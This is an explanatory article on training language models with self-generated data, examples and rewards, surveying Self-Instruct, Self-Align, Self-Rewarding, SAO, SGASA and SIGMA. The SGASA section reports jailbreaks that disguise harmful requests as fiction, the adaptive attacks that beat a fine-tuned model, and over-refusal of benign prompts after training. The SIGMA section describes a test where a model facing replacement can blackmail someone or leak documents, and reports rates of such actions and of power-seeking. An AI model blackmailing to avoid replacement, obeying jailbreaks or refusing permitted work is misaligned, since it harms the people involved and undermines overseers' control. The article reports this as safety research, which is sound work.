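# Self-alignment of language models without human annotation: how it works and where it fails

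## What is self-alignment without human annotation?

Self-alignment trains a language model towards intended behaviour using examples, choices or rewards that the model itself produces. Usually, people supply this guidance by writing sample answers, rating the model's answers, or marking which of two answers they prefer. The answers, ratings and preferences that people supply for individual training examples are called human annotation. Researchers have built methods that reduce it to a few hundred lines or, nominally, to nothing.

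*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-alignment" more narrowly to mean training that shifts a model's behaviour towards the model's own descriptions of that behaviour. The wider sense is more useful for comparing methods.

### How developers ordinarily train an assistant

Training starts with pretraining. A developer runs a very large body of text, much of it from the web, through a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters so that it gives high probability to the next token (a word or piece of a word) at each position. The result is a base model. Given the question "How long can I keep cooked rice in the fridge?", a base model may well continue with four more kitchen questions, because many web pages list such questions together. The answer may be stored in its parameters, but the model hasn't yet been trained to give it on request. Predicting the next token on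 a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model.

Supervised fine-tuning closes part of that gap. People write good answers, and the developer trains the model further to reproduce them. For the rice question, a contractor might write two sentences that give a number of days and warn the reader to chill the rice quickly. Training maximises the sum of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over pairs of a prompt $x$ and a written answer $y$, where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ given $x$ under the model with parameters $\theta$.

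Comparing answers is often easier than writing them, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. The model produces two answers to the rice question. Answer A gives a number of days; answer B advises the user to go by the smell. A labeller marks A as better. From many such comparisons the developer trains a second network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number $r(x, y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties those numbers to the labellers' choices:

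$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x, A) - r(x, B)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, labellers should prefer answer A half the time, and if A's reward is higher by 2, they should prefer it about 88% of the time. In the last stage, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, weighted by a constant $\beta$, keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on.

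For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to label data. The fine-tuning data covered about 13,000 prompts and the comparison data 33,000. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels. Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The human labels therefore improved the model a great deal, and a method that drops them has to get that improvement from another source.

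Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Their starting point is the RLHF objective just described, reward minus penalty. The best possible model under that objective determines the reward of each answer, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. What remains is the quantity $\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which measures how much more probable the trained model makes an answer than the reference model (usually the fine-tuned model from the stage before) did. Put this in place of $r$ in the formula above and the loss for the rice pair is

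$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(A \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(B \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

Each update raises the probability of A relative to B, and the updates are largest where the model still ranks the pair incorrectly. DPO matters for self-alignment because it needs only pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The same formula applies whether a contractor or the model chose the preferred response.

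### Why researchers want to drop the labels

One reason to avoid human annotation is its cost. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) counts 77,000 annotations for InstructGPT, 161,000 for OpenAssistant and 15,000 for Dolly-V2, against fewer than 300 lines for its own assistant, Dromedary. The comparison is rough, because a line of Dromedary's data may be a general principle, which does a different job from one preference label, but the gap is large enough to be meaningful anyway. The count also includes Alpaca, whose 52,000 examples came from another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Training on a stronger model's output, known as distillation, is a cheap way to get data, but it still relies on the human labels used to train the stronger model. Sun and colleagues distinguish their approach from distillation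 for this reason.

The other reason is that people judge some tasks badly. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), five annotators read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and tried to identify the man's. They were right 60% of the time. A model trained on the correct labels reached about 80%, so the annotators' labels would have been a poor guide to what the model could do. This was one unusual task with only a few annotators, and it was chosen because the bloggers' self-reported details provided correct answers. The cases that motivate the research are harder to measure because nobody has correct answers for them.

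Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that a reward model trained on human preferences may be limited by human performance and, because developers then freeze it, cannot improve as the language model does.

### The three-step loop

Most self-alignment methods follow the same basic loop. The model first produces candidates, say four answers to the rice question. A selection step then picks among them using the model's own judgement or probabilities. The developer fine-tunes the model on the winner, or applies DPO to a winner and a loser, and may repeat the loop with the updated model. A pseudo-label is a model-generated answer or rating that training treats as correct.

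Some methods put nearly all the effort into the first step. In Self-Align, the method behind Dromedary, a base model writes answers with a list of principles in its prompt and is then trained on those answers. It doesn't need to compare candidate answers because the principles guide the model before it writes. Self-Instruct, an older method, applies the same idea to the questions. The model starts from 175 instructions written by people and writes new ones, and a filter removes the poor and repetitive ones. Constitutional AI falls between the first and second steps. The model criticises and revises its own answer using a written rule, and AI-generated preferences later replace human ones.

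A second family of methods uses a prompt to make the selection. Yuan and colleagues have the model score its own answers out of five. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-Alignment Optimization (SAO), in which the model also writes the user's question and then ranks two of its own answers to it. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) selects among safety guidelines instead of answers. Its method has a model draft and revise a guideline several times, keeps the version that scores best when the model applies it to a set of test prompts, and trains the model to behave as though that guideline were still in its prompt.

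Other methods compute the selection from the model's samples or probabilities instead of asking the model to choose. The simplest is majority vote, which samples an answer many times and takes the most frequent final answer as the pseudo-label. Other methods use the model's confidence. For example, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) sets the reward of an answer to $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the log-probability that the current model gives it. If answer A has a log-probability of −12 and answer B has one of −15, A's reward is higher by 3, whether or not A is correct. Rewards like this, which have no outside check, are called intrinsic rewards. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the algorithm of Wen and colleagues, also uses probabilities, but it labels a whole dataset at once. It searches for a set of labels, such as "true" and "false", that predict one another well and do not contradict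 each other.

In each of these cases, the model that wrote the candidates also supplies the information used to select among them, so the loop adds no new facts about rice. If the model ranks answer B above answer A, DPO will push it towards B as efficiently as it would push it towards A if the ranking were reversed.

### Self-selection prompting and memorisation

Two weak points follow from this arrangement, and both need a definition.

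Self-selection prompting means prompting a model to score, compare or filter its own outputs, so that its choice becomes the training signal. In the rice case, the prompt would contain the question, answers A and B, a few criteria such as accuracy and completeness, and a request for a ranking. The phrase is descriptive, and there is no single established name. Yuan and colleagues use "LLM-as-a-Judge" prompting, Yin and colleagues use "self-judgment", Wang and colleagues use "self-evaluation", and "self-curation" also appears.

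None of these terms quite fits. "LLM-as-a-judge" is the most common, but it is too broad. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the use of language models to evaluate outputs from humans or other models, which includes much ordinary testing where the judge never sees its own work. The same survey lists known faults of such judges, including that they tend to favour models similar to themselves and occasionally invent criteria. Favouring similar models matters more when a model judges its own outputs and the verdicts are used directly for training than when it ranks other people's systems. The label is also applied to methods that use no judging prompt. *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, for example, puts its log-probability reward under the heading "LLM-as-a-Judge Self-Reward". Confidence-based rewards and self-selection prompting are worth distinguishing because they can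 fail in different ways.

Memorisation means reproducing stored training content, or fitting particular examples, without learning a rule that carries over to new cases. Stored knowledge is not a problem in itself, since all these methods try to draw on what the model learned in pretraining, but it can make test results misleading. Suppose a food-safety page in the training data contained both a test question about rice and its answer. The trained model gets the question right and the experimenters record better judgement about food, but the model still fails on cooked lentils. Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in earlier training data, and outsiders often cannot check for it. Wen and colleagues concede that they could not rule it out directly for their experiments on Meta's Llama models, because they had no access to the pretraining text. They do offer indirect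 evidence against it, including a run with Claude 4 Sonnet on data that they state was not in that model's pretraining corpus.

The model can also memorise the pseudo-labels it generates in the loop. If it has marked "go by the smell" as the better answer, training can fit that choice perfectly. The model then agrees more with its labels while its advice gets worse.

### What people still supply

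Even methods that use no human annotation depend on human input in a broad sense, because people wrote most of the text that the base model learned from. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of ICM and related methods, describes the optimisation itself as unsupervised, but the method as semi-supervised when considered as part of the full training pipeline. In that account, the pretrained model serves as the prior, which determines what counts as a coherent set of answers.

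Under the narrower definition, which counts only answers, ratings and preferences for individual training examples, the methods come apart.

| Input | Self-Align | Self-Rewarding | SAO | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Base model (LLaMA-65b) | Base model (Llama 2 70B) | Instruction-tuned models (Gemma-2-9B-it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | Base models (Llama 3.1, Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| Questions or prompts | 195 seed prompts | Human-written seed prompts, extended by Llama 2-Chat 70B | Personas from a collection built out of web data | Existing questions with candidate answers |
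| Human-written answers used as examples | 5 worked examples | 3,200 | None | None |
| Human rankings or labels | None | Rankings, used to filter 1,630 judging examples | None | None |
| Principles, rubric or rules | 16 principles | Five-point scoring rubric | Ranking prompt with four criteria | Task wording and consistency rules |

Self-Rewarding starts from what Yuan and colleagues describe as a small amount of human-annotated seed data. It also relies on human annotation indirectly, because the new prompts were written by Llama 2-Chat, which had been trained on nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human preference judgements, by Wen and colleagues' count. This indirect reliance is probably minor, since Llama 2-Chat supplied only questions, and Yuan and colleagues report that the model in training can write these too. They also used another company's model, Claude 2, to compare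 the latest answers with the previous ones every 200 steps, which helped determine when to stop training.

Yin and colleagues call SAO "fully self-synthetic", which is fair for the training data, since the model writes the questions and answers and picks the better answer in each pair. But SAO starts from chat models that Google and Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. The models' ability to rank two answers sensibly, which SAO relies on, may come in large part from that earlier tuning. Self-Align avoids this by starting from a base model, but it needs five worked examples and a page of principles, and its title refers only to "minimal human supervision".

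ICM comes closest to being literally "without human annotation", because it starts from base models and uses no correct labels in training. People still choose the questions, phrase the task ("response A is more helpful and harmless than response B") and write down which pairs of labels would contradict each other. When the aim is alignment, Wen and colleagues suggest that people should also keep writing the constitution, the rules an assistant has to follow, and check that the model interprets those rules as intended.

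## How does a model write its own training examples?

A training example for an assistant consists of a request and a good answer to it. A base model can write both because it continues the pattern in its prompt. If the prompt lists eight numbered tasks, for example, the model is likely to write a ninth. Researchers call this in-context learning. It makes text easy to produce, but many of the answers are poor. Self-alignment methods differ mainly in where they get their standard for a good answer.

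### New tasks from old ones

The standard in *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) is little more than a set of examples to imitate. The paper applied the method to GPT-3 itself. Each round puts eight instructions in the prompt, six from the 175 human-written tasks and two that the model wrote earlier, and the model adds new ones. A second prompt has the model identify which new instructions are classification tasks, meaning tasks with a small set of possible answers. For most tasks, the model then writes an input followed by an output. For classification tasks, it picks the label first and writes an input to fit, because writing the input first tended to produce inputs that favoured one label. For a task about detecting grammar errors, for instance, the model usually wrote grammatical sentences.

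A filter drops any instruction that scores 0.7 or more on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences, when compared with one already in the pool. It also drops instructions that mention images or graphs, and examples that give different outputs for the same input. It doesn't check whether the answers are right. The process yielded 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples, and one of the researchers checked 200 of the instructions by hand. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the output was correct in only 58%, and all the parts were valid in 54%.

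Nearly half the examples had something wrong with them, but training on them still raised GPT-3's score for overlap with the reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100 on 119 unseen language tasks. An early InstructGPT model scored 40.8. GPT-3's low starting point probably explains much of the gain. Before this training, it tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive text and to continue past the point where it should have stopped, and even an example with a wrong answer shows what an answer looks like and where it ends.

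The researchers also wrote 252 practical instructions and graded the responses themselves. When answers with minor errors counted as acceptable, the self-trained model came within 5% of the same InstructGPT model. Gains nearly levelled off after 16,000 instructions. Rewriting the outputs with a later InstructGPT model improved the result by another 10%, so the quality of the answers limited the model more than the number of tasks did.

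### Checking an answer against a written rule

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in the same year, addresses answer quality directly in its critique-and-revision stage. Suppose a user asks how to get into someone else's email account, and the model's first answer explains phishing. A prompt then gives the model a written rule, and the model should point out that the answer helps with a crime and rewrite it as a refusal. The developer fine-tunes the model on the revised answers.

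The rule gives the model a standard that Self-Instruct lacks, but the model has to be able to apply it. Sun and colleagues point out that self-critique needs a model that has already been through some RLHF, presumably because a base model does not reliably follow instructions such as "criticise this answer". The process therefore still relies on human preference labels at an earlier stage.

### Self-Align: one question through four stages

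Self-Align avoids that dependence by showing the model the rules before it answers. The question "What is the weather like in New York today?" is a good example because Sun and colleagues tried it on the finished assistant, Dromedary.

The first stage produces questions. Sun and colleagues ran ordinary Self-Instruct and also listed 20 types of question that a fixed model cannot answer or is likely to get wrong, such as those that need legal expertise or real-time information. For each type, the base model, LLaMA-65b, proposes topics and then writes questions on them. Given the type "real-time information" and the topic "weather", it might well produce the New York question. The two methods together produced about 367,000 prompts.

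In the second stage, the base model answers with 16 principles and five worked examples in its prompt. Each example includes a passage of "internal thoughts" that picks out the relevant principles before the answer. In one example, a user asks who the US president is in 2025. In the thoughts that Sun and colleagues wrote for it, the assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and selects the rules on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge. It then admits that it cannot know the answer and offers what it does know. The weather question is very similar, so the model should admit that it has no live data and suggest a forecast site.

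The third stage, principle engraving, removes the need for the long prompt. The second stage samples an answer $y$ from $p_\theta(y \mid c, x)$, where $c$ is the principles and worked examples and $x$ is the question. Training then raises $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of the same answer when the model sees only the question. Training also leaves out the internal thoughts. After filtering, this stage used 258,878 question-answer pairs. Dropping the prompt frees about 1,800 tokens on every request, and Sun and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model did better on alignment benchmarks than the base model with the full prompt. They think this is because training directly on good answers generalises to new questions, but they did not test this explanation.

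The resulting model's answers were often too short, and it sometimes recited a relevant Wikipedia passage instead of addressing the question. The fourth stage, verbose cloning, was meant to fix both problems. Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt asking for fuller answers, had the third-stage model use it to answer the questions again, and trained the base model on the 358,777 results.

The final Dromedary still gets the weather question wrong. Its response starts as an answer about today's weather in New York but then gives the city's population and land area. The base LLaMA model had made up a windy day with a high of 18°C, so Self-Align removed the false forecast. But Dromedary's response doesn't state that the model lacks the information, even though one of the five worked examples shows how to do this. Vicuna, a model distilled from ChatGPT conversations, gave the answer that the principles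 call for.

### What Self-Align took and what it achieved

The "fewer than 300 lines" of human input consist of 216 items: 175 general seed tasks, 20 question types, 16 principles and five worked examples. This count excludes the prompt for verbose cloning and 910 question-answer pairs, adapted from the Vicuna project, that help the model identify itself correctly. Including them would barely affect the comparison with InstructGPT, but the pairs outnumber the items counted.

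Dromedary chose the better answer in 83% of about 200 pairs that test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 77% for LLaMA and 87% for ChatGPT. It had scored 85% before verbose cloning. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, verbose cloning lowered the share of truthful answers from 74% to 72% but raised the share that were both truthful and informative from 57% to 61%. Sun and colleagues call the loss a "verbose tax". Specially trained models graded the TruthfulQA answers. GPT-4 compared the chatbots on open-ended questions and preferred Dromedary to Alpaca and text-davinci-003, but not to ChatGPT or Vicuna. Sun and colleagues left human evaluation for future work.

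"Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision" lists four limits. The base model's knowledge may be incomplete or out of date. Principles are hard to write, because nobody can foresee every situation and principles can conflict. The model may not generalise to every application. It also sometimes breaks the principles. When asked about Zhiqing Sun, the paper's first author, it invented a computer scientist born in 1966 with a post at Santa Cruz. This last limit is the most serious for the method, because the training is meant to make the model follow the principles.

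A later version, Dromedary-2, did better without verbose cloning. It started from Llama 2, which accepts longer prompts, and used improved worked examples. The short answers may therefore have come more from the original examples than from principle engraving.

### Questions for answers that already exist

If models are better at writing questions than answers, the answers can come from text that people have already written. Li, Yu and colleagues at Meta took this approach in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023). Given a passage from a food-safety page on storing leftovers, their model would write a question such as "How long can I keep cooked rice in the fridge?" The passage then becomes the answer in a training example.

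The method starts with 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers. The researchers fine-tune LLaMA on these pairs in reverse, which gives a model of $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of an instruction $x$ given an answer $y$. They use it to generate an instruction for each of 502,000 passages from a web collection. Because people wrote the passages, wrong answers are less likely than in Self-Instruct, but an instruction may not fit its passage, or the passage may make a poor reply. So another copy of LLaMA, fine-tuned on the 3,200 pairs in the normal direction, scores every new pair out of five, and only the best 41,821 go into the final training set. The researchers score and train twice, using the improved model to score the second time.

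When Li and colleagues trained on pairs without this filtering, adding more pairs did not improve performance. The 65-billion-parameter version of their model, Humpback, trained on both the filtered pairs and the human-written ones, beat text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of comparisons. Guanaco, trained on 9,000 human-written examples from the same source, won 71.8%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and crowdworkers who compared answers side by side had roughly similar preferences. Llama 2-Chat, which used far more human annotation, won 92.7%, compared with 87.9% for Humpback trained from the same 70-billion-parameter base.

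The web pairs work best as a supplement to the human-written pairs. On their own, they did no better than the human-written ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the human-written pairs show how an assistant should reply, while the web text widens the range of subjects. Humpback scored 59.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 54.8% for plain LLaMA. But LLaMA reached 63.4% when its prompt included five solved questions, which suggests that it already had much of the knowledge and that Humpback did not simply learn new facts from the web passages.

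Guo, Yao and colleagues (2024) start with even less in *Human-Instruction-Free LLM Self-Alignment with Limited Samples*, using fewer than 100 examples from the domain of interest. Their method retrieves relevant examples and places them in the prompt, and the model imitates them to write new ones. Fine-tuning on the new examples gives a better model, which repeats the process. The method uses no written principles or labelled rewards, so the model learns the standard only from the examples. This is convenient when good behaviour is easier to show than to describe, but developers have no explicit rule to inspect or correct.

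### SAO: questions, answers and preferences

The more recent methods start from instruction-tuned models, which can produce more of the training data.

In SAO, the model writes even the questions. Each one begins with a persona, a short description of a kind of person, and the model writes a question that such a person might ask. When Yin and colleagues left out the personas, 45.7% of the questions were repeats, compared with 0.7% with personas, and the trained model's win rate was about ten points lower. Questions from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset, gave even worse results. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's mathematics and reasoning problems, which have correct answers that the model struggles to get right. SAO's questions are mostly open-ended, so the method largely avoids cases where the model's preference could be plainly wrong.

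For training they chose SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|A|} \log p_\theta(A \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|B|} \log p_\theta(B \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the lengths of the answers in tokens. Dividing by length stops a long answer from scoring badly just because it has more tokens, and the margin $\gamma$ requires A's score to exceed B's by a set amount. Much of SAO's success comes from using SimPO. On the same 10,000 examples, SimPO raised Gemma-2-9B-it's win rate from 39% to 74%, while DPO raised it only to 50%.

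The main experiment used 60,000 examples. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-Turbo compares a model's answers with its own, Gemma's win rate rose from 38.1% to 66.0%. The length-controlled rate, which corrects for judges' preference for long answers, rose less, from 51.1% to 69.2%, so some of the raw gain probably reflects longer answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose from 22.6% to 39.0%, or from 22.9% to 33.3% when corrected for length. Other AI judges also preferred the trained Gemma, but Yin and colleagues report no human grading. Gemma's average on six tests with fixed answers barely changed, from 74.3 to 74.4, though its score on grade-school mathematics fell by two points.

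Yin and colleagues also tested how much it matters which model writes the answers. When Gemma chose between answers written by Llama, the trained Gemma won 72.7% of comparisons, compared with 74.1% when it learned from its own answers. When Llama chose, the trained Gemma won about 34%, which is below untrained Gemma, regardless of which model wrote the answers. In this setting, how well the answers were chosen mattered much more than which model wrote them.

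### SGASA: the model writes the rule

Self-Align uses principles written by people, but in SGASA, which first appeared in November 2025, the model writes its own. Wang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind Self-Instruct, designed SGASA to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as fiction or teaching material. A fixed policy may not anticipate a new disguise, so the model drafts a guideline from a small set of prompts labelled harmful or benign. The labels come from existing datasets, so the method still depends on some outside judgement.

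The model first expands the set by writing similar prompts. It then applies its guideline to 200 of them and collects its mistakes, up to eight harmful prompts it answered and eight benign ones it refused. It uses these mistakes to rewrite the whole guideline. After four rewrites, it keeps whichever of the five versions scores best on a separate set of prompts. The researchers then build the guideline into the model using the step that Self-Align calls principle engraving, with a rule-based check to discard answers that wrongly refuse or comply. A round of DPO on the model's remaining errors made little further difference overall.

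The table gives results on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts. Each figure is the average of the percentage of harmful prompts that got no unsafe answer and the percentage of benign prompts that the model did not refuse. A fixed rule identified explicit refusals, and GPT-4o judged everything else. When people graded the output of the trained 8B and 14B models, their scores differed from the automatic ones by about seven points on average but ranked the models in the same order.

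| Qwen3 model | No guidance | OpenAI's usage policies in the prompt | Own guideline in the prompt | Own guideline trained in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 70.7 | 86.0 | 77.6 | Not tested |
| 8B | 72.6 | 89.6 | 96.0 | 86.7 |
| 14B | 74.3 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 87.6 |

The two larger models wrote guidelines that worked better than OpenAI's published policy, but the smallest, a 4B model, did not. The main problem was the guideline it wrote, since it scored 92.8 when it used the 8B model's. The 8B model's guideline includes an instruction to refuse certain requests "even in a fictional context", whereas the 4B model's treats a clearly fictional setting as a reason to answer, a loophole that jailbreaks often use. Wang and colleagues also ran Self-Align on the same models, and the 8B model's score was still 72.6 after supervised fine-tuning. General principles about candour and helpfulness, like those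 in Self-Align, seem to do little against this kind of attack.

Training the guideline into the model loses some of the benefit, mainly because the model becomes too cautious. The 8B model answered 96.7% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts before training and 83.3% afterwards. It also remained vulnerable to attackers who adapt. An automated search that tried about a dozen prompts per harmful request succeeded 76% of the time against the original 8B model and 51% against the fine-tuned one.

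### SIGMA: the model writes the test and the marking scheme

In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) return to a human-written standard but have the model do nearly everything else. The researchers, at Apple and Johns Hopkins University, start with a model specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave and why. Their eight-section specification draws on Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They add a list of 12 domains and three threat models (possible sources of misaligned behaviour). The model is Qwen 3.6-27B, which had already been trained to reason and follow instructions.

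The model uses this material to write dilemmas in pairs. The two versions of a dilemma differ in one fact that changes the right behaviour, such as whether anyone has authorised the action. For each version, the model writes a prompt and a rubric listing specific points that a good response must satisfy. It also writes sample responses that should pass or fail, and uses them to check the rubric. A pair is kept only if the rubrics agree with the specification and if the model fails at least one rubric point when it answers both prompts afresh. The second condition removes dilemmas that are too easy to teach the model anything. This process produced 7,137 pairs.

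The same model then grades its own answers. With $M$ rubric points and $K$ sections in the specification, the reward is

$$R = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{rubric}_j\right) \times \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{spec}_k\right)$$

where each term is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An answer that satisfies four of five rubric points and six of the eight sections gets $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$. One version of SIGMA uses this reward for reinforcement learning. The other samples 16 answers with the specification in the prompt, keeps the best one that passes every section, and fine-tunes the model on it, again without the specification.

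All the training prompts are single-turn descriptions of dilemmas, but in several of the tests the model acts as an agent over many steps. In Agentic Misalignment, for example, it manages email, learns that it faces replacement, and can blackmail someone or leak documents.

| Test | Before | SIGMA, fine-tuning | SIGMA, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm: extent of harmful tasks carried out (lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
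| Agentic Misalignment: unethical actions, % (lower is better) | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| InstrumentalEval: power-seeking responses, % (lower is better) | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 |
| SycophancyEval: correct after the user objects, % | 84.2 | 86.3 | 85.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level science, % | 85.2 | 82.0 | 84.2 |

SycophancyEval counts correct final answers, so it depends less on judgment than InstrumentalEval, where a judge decides whether a response shows power-seeking. Of the four safety tests, SycophancyEval also shows the smallest improvement. The fine-tuned version scored three points lower on the science questions, a modest drop.

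Zhang and colleagues found that SIGMA did better than two older methods when all three used the same model and specification. The older methods were the critique-and-revision stage of Constitutional AI and Deliberative Alignment, which trains a model to reason explicitly about a written policy. Fine-tuning with Deliberative Alignment left unethical actions on Agentic Misalignment at 11.6%. For these comparisons, the model wrote about 15,000 prompts directly from the list of domains and threat models, without the dilemma pairs or rubrics. In a pilot, the model answered a sample of those prompts with the specification in view, and every answer passed the model's own specification check, so the check had nothing to filter out. The rubrics made a difference even on SIGMA's harder prompts, where training on the specification reward alone raised the AgentHarm score to 26.7, worse than before any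 training.

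## How does a model pick its own best answers when asked to?

The model receives a self-selection prompt, which instructs it to judge its own answers. It writes a short assessment that ends in a verdict, such as "Score: 4", and a script extracts the verdict and turns it into training data. This needs no separate reward model, because the model judges answers by following an instruction, as it does for other tasks.

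### Four forms of the request

The model can score one answer at a time against a rubric. The developer can use the score directly as a reward, keep only answers above a threshold, or pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) uses a very simple version as a baseline. A frozen copy of the model is given one answer without the alternatives, and its yes or no becomes a reward of 1 or 0. But a better and a worse answer can easily get the same score when the model judges them separately.

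Comparing two answers avoids this and produces a preference pair directly, as in SAO. The developer has to decide whether the model must choose A or B, or can also answer "tie" or "unclear". *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) lists both options, though it trains judges on correct labels and so isn't self-alignment. A forced choice gives a pair for every prompt, even when the two answers are equally good.

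When there are more than two answers, the model can choose the best by comparing them all at once or by scoring each one. The chosen answer becomes an example for fine-tuning. SIGMA, for instance, keeps one answer out of 16.

A model can also use the same kind of score to filter a dataset. It decides whether each example is good enough to keep, even when there is only one answer per question. Humpback's training set was filtered this way.

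| Form | Verdict | What training receives |
|---|---|---|
| Score one answer | A number, or yes or no | A reward, or scores from which to build pairs or a filter |
| Compare two answers | A or B, sometimes a tie | A preference pair |
| Choose the best of several | One answer | An example to imitate |
| Filter a dataset | Keep or drop | A smaller set of examples to imitate |

Preference pairs can improve a model when examples to imitate do not. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned on 11,254 answers to which their model had given full marks. The fine-tuned model won 29% of comparisons with a model that had not seen those answers and lost 30%, so the extra examples made no difference. Preference pairs built from the same kind of scores did help. This is probably because the model could already write the high-scoring answers, whereas a pair also shows it what to avoid.

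### How Self-Rewarding teaches the model to judge

Self-Rewarding Language Models starts from Llama 2 70B, a base model, and Open Assistant, a public dataset of human-written answers with human rankings. The rankings don't include scores out of five or written reasons, so Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on 3,200 question-and-answer examples from the dataset and had it generate both for the ranked answers. They kept its assessments only when the scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. They also discarded some of the assessments that gave a 4, because the model gave that score so often. This left 1,630 judging examples for training and 541 for testing. They then trained the base model on the 3,200 question-and-answer examples and the 1,630 judging examples to produce the first model, M1.

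The scoring prompt awards up to five points, which add up:

1. The answer is relevant and gives some information.
2. It covers a substantial part of the question.
3. It answers the basic elements in a useful way.
4. It is clearly written as an AI assistant's reply, and is direct, comprehensive and well organised.
5. It fits the question perfectly, with expert knowledge and nothing extraneous.

The model then justifies its total in up to 100 words and states the score. No point is given specifically for correctness, although a judge might count accuracy under "useful" or "expert knowledge". The prompt also tells the model to use web search, which it could not do.

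The wording of the prompt made a big difference. Before the model had seen any judging examples, its scores agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of answer pairs under this prompt, but on only 26.6% under the prompt Li and colleagues wrote for instruction backtranslation, which describes five quality levels and asks the model to pick one. Yuan and colleagues think separate points are easier for the model because they break the judgement into smaller parts.

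### From four answers to one training pair

In each round of self-training, the model writes four answers to every new prompt. It scores each answer three times, because the scores vary between attempts, and a script averages the results. The example below uses the prompt "How long can I keep cooked rice in the fridge?" and invented scores.

| Answer | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: gives a number of days and says to chill the rice quickly, in two sentences | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
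| B: advises the user to go by the smell | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 |
| C: gives the same advice as A, plus six paragraphs on containers, freezing and reheating | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 |
| D: explains how to cook rice | 1, 2, 1 | 1.33 |

Answer C has the highest average and D the lowest, so they become the preferred and rejected answers. Training doesn't use A or B, so the model learns nothing directly from this prompt about why A is safer than B, even though that difference matters most to someone with old rice.

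DPO then trains on the pair. With C as the preferred answer and D as the rejected one, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(C \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(C \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(D \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(D \mid x)}\right)$$

The fractions come from the best possible model under the RLHF objective, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes as

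$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This model raises or lowers the reference probabilities according to the reward. $Z(x)$, which makes the adjusted probabilities add up to 1, is the term that cancels between C and D.

At the start of a round, the model in training is usually identical to the reference model, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of C by 4 and lowers that of D by 6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the bracket equals $0.1 \times (4 + 6) = 1$ and the loss falls to about 0.31. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller change in the probabilities would give the same loss, so the model would stay closer to the reference.

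The loss depends on which answer scored higher, but not on how much higher. C's 3.33-point lead over D has the same effect as a lead of a third of a point would. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses a variant that uses the size of the difference, though its rewards are log-probabilities instead of prompted scores.

### Ties and long answers

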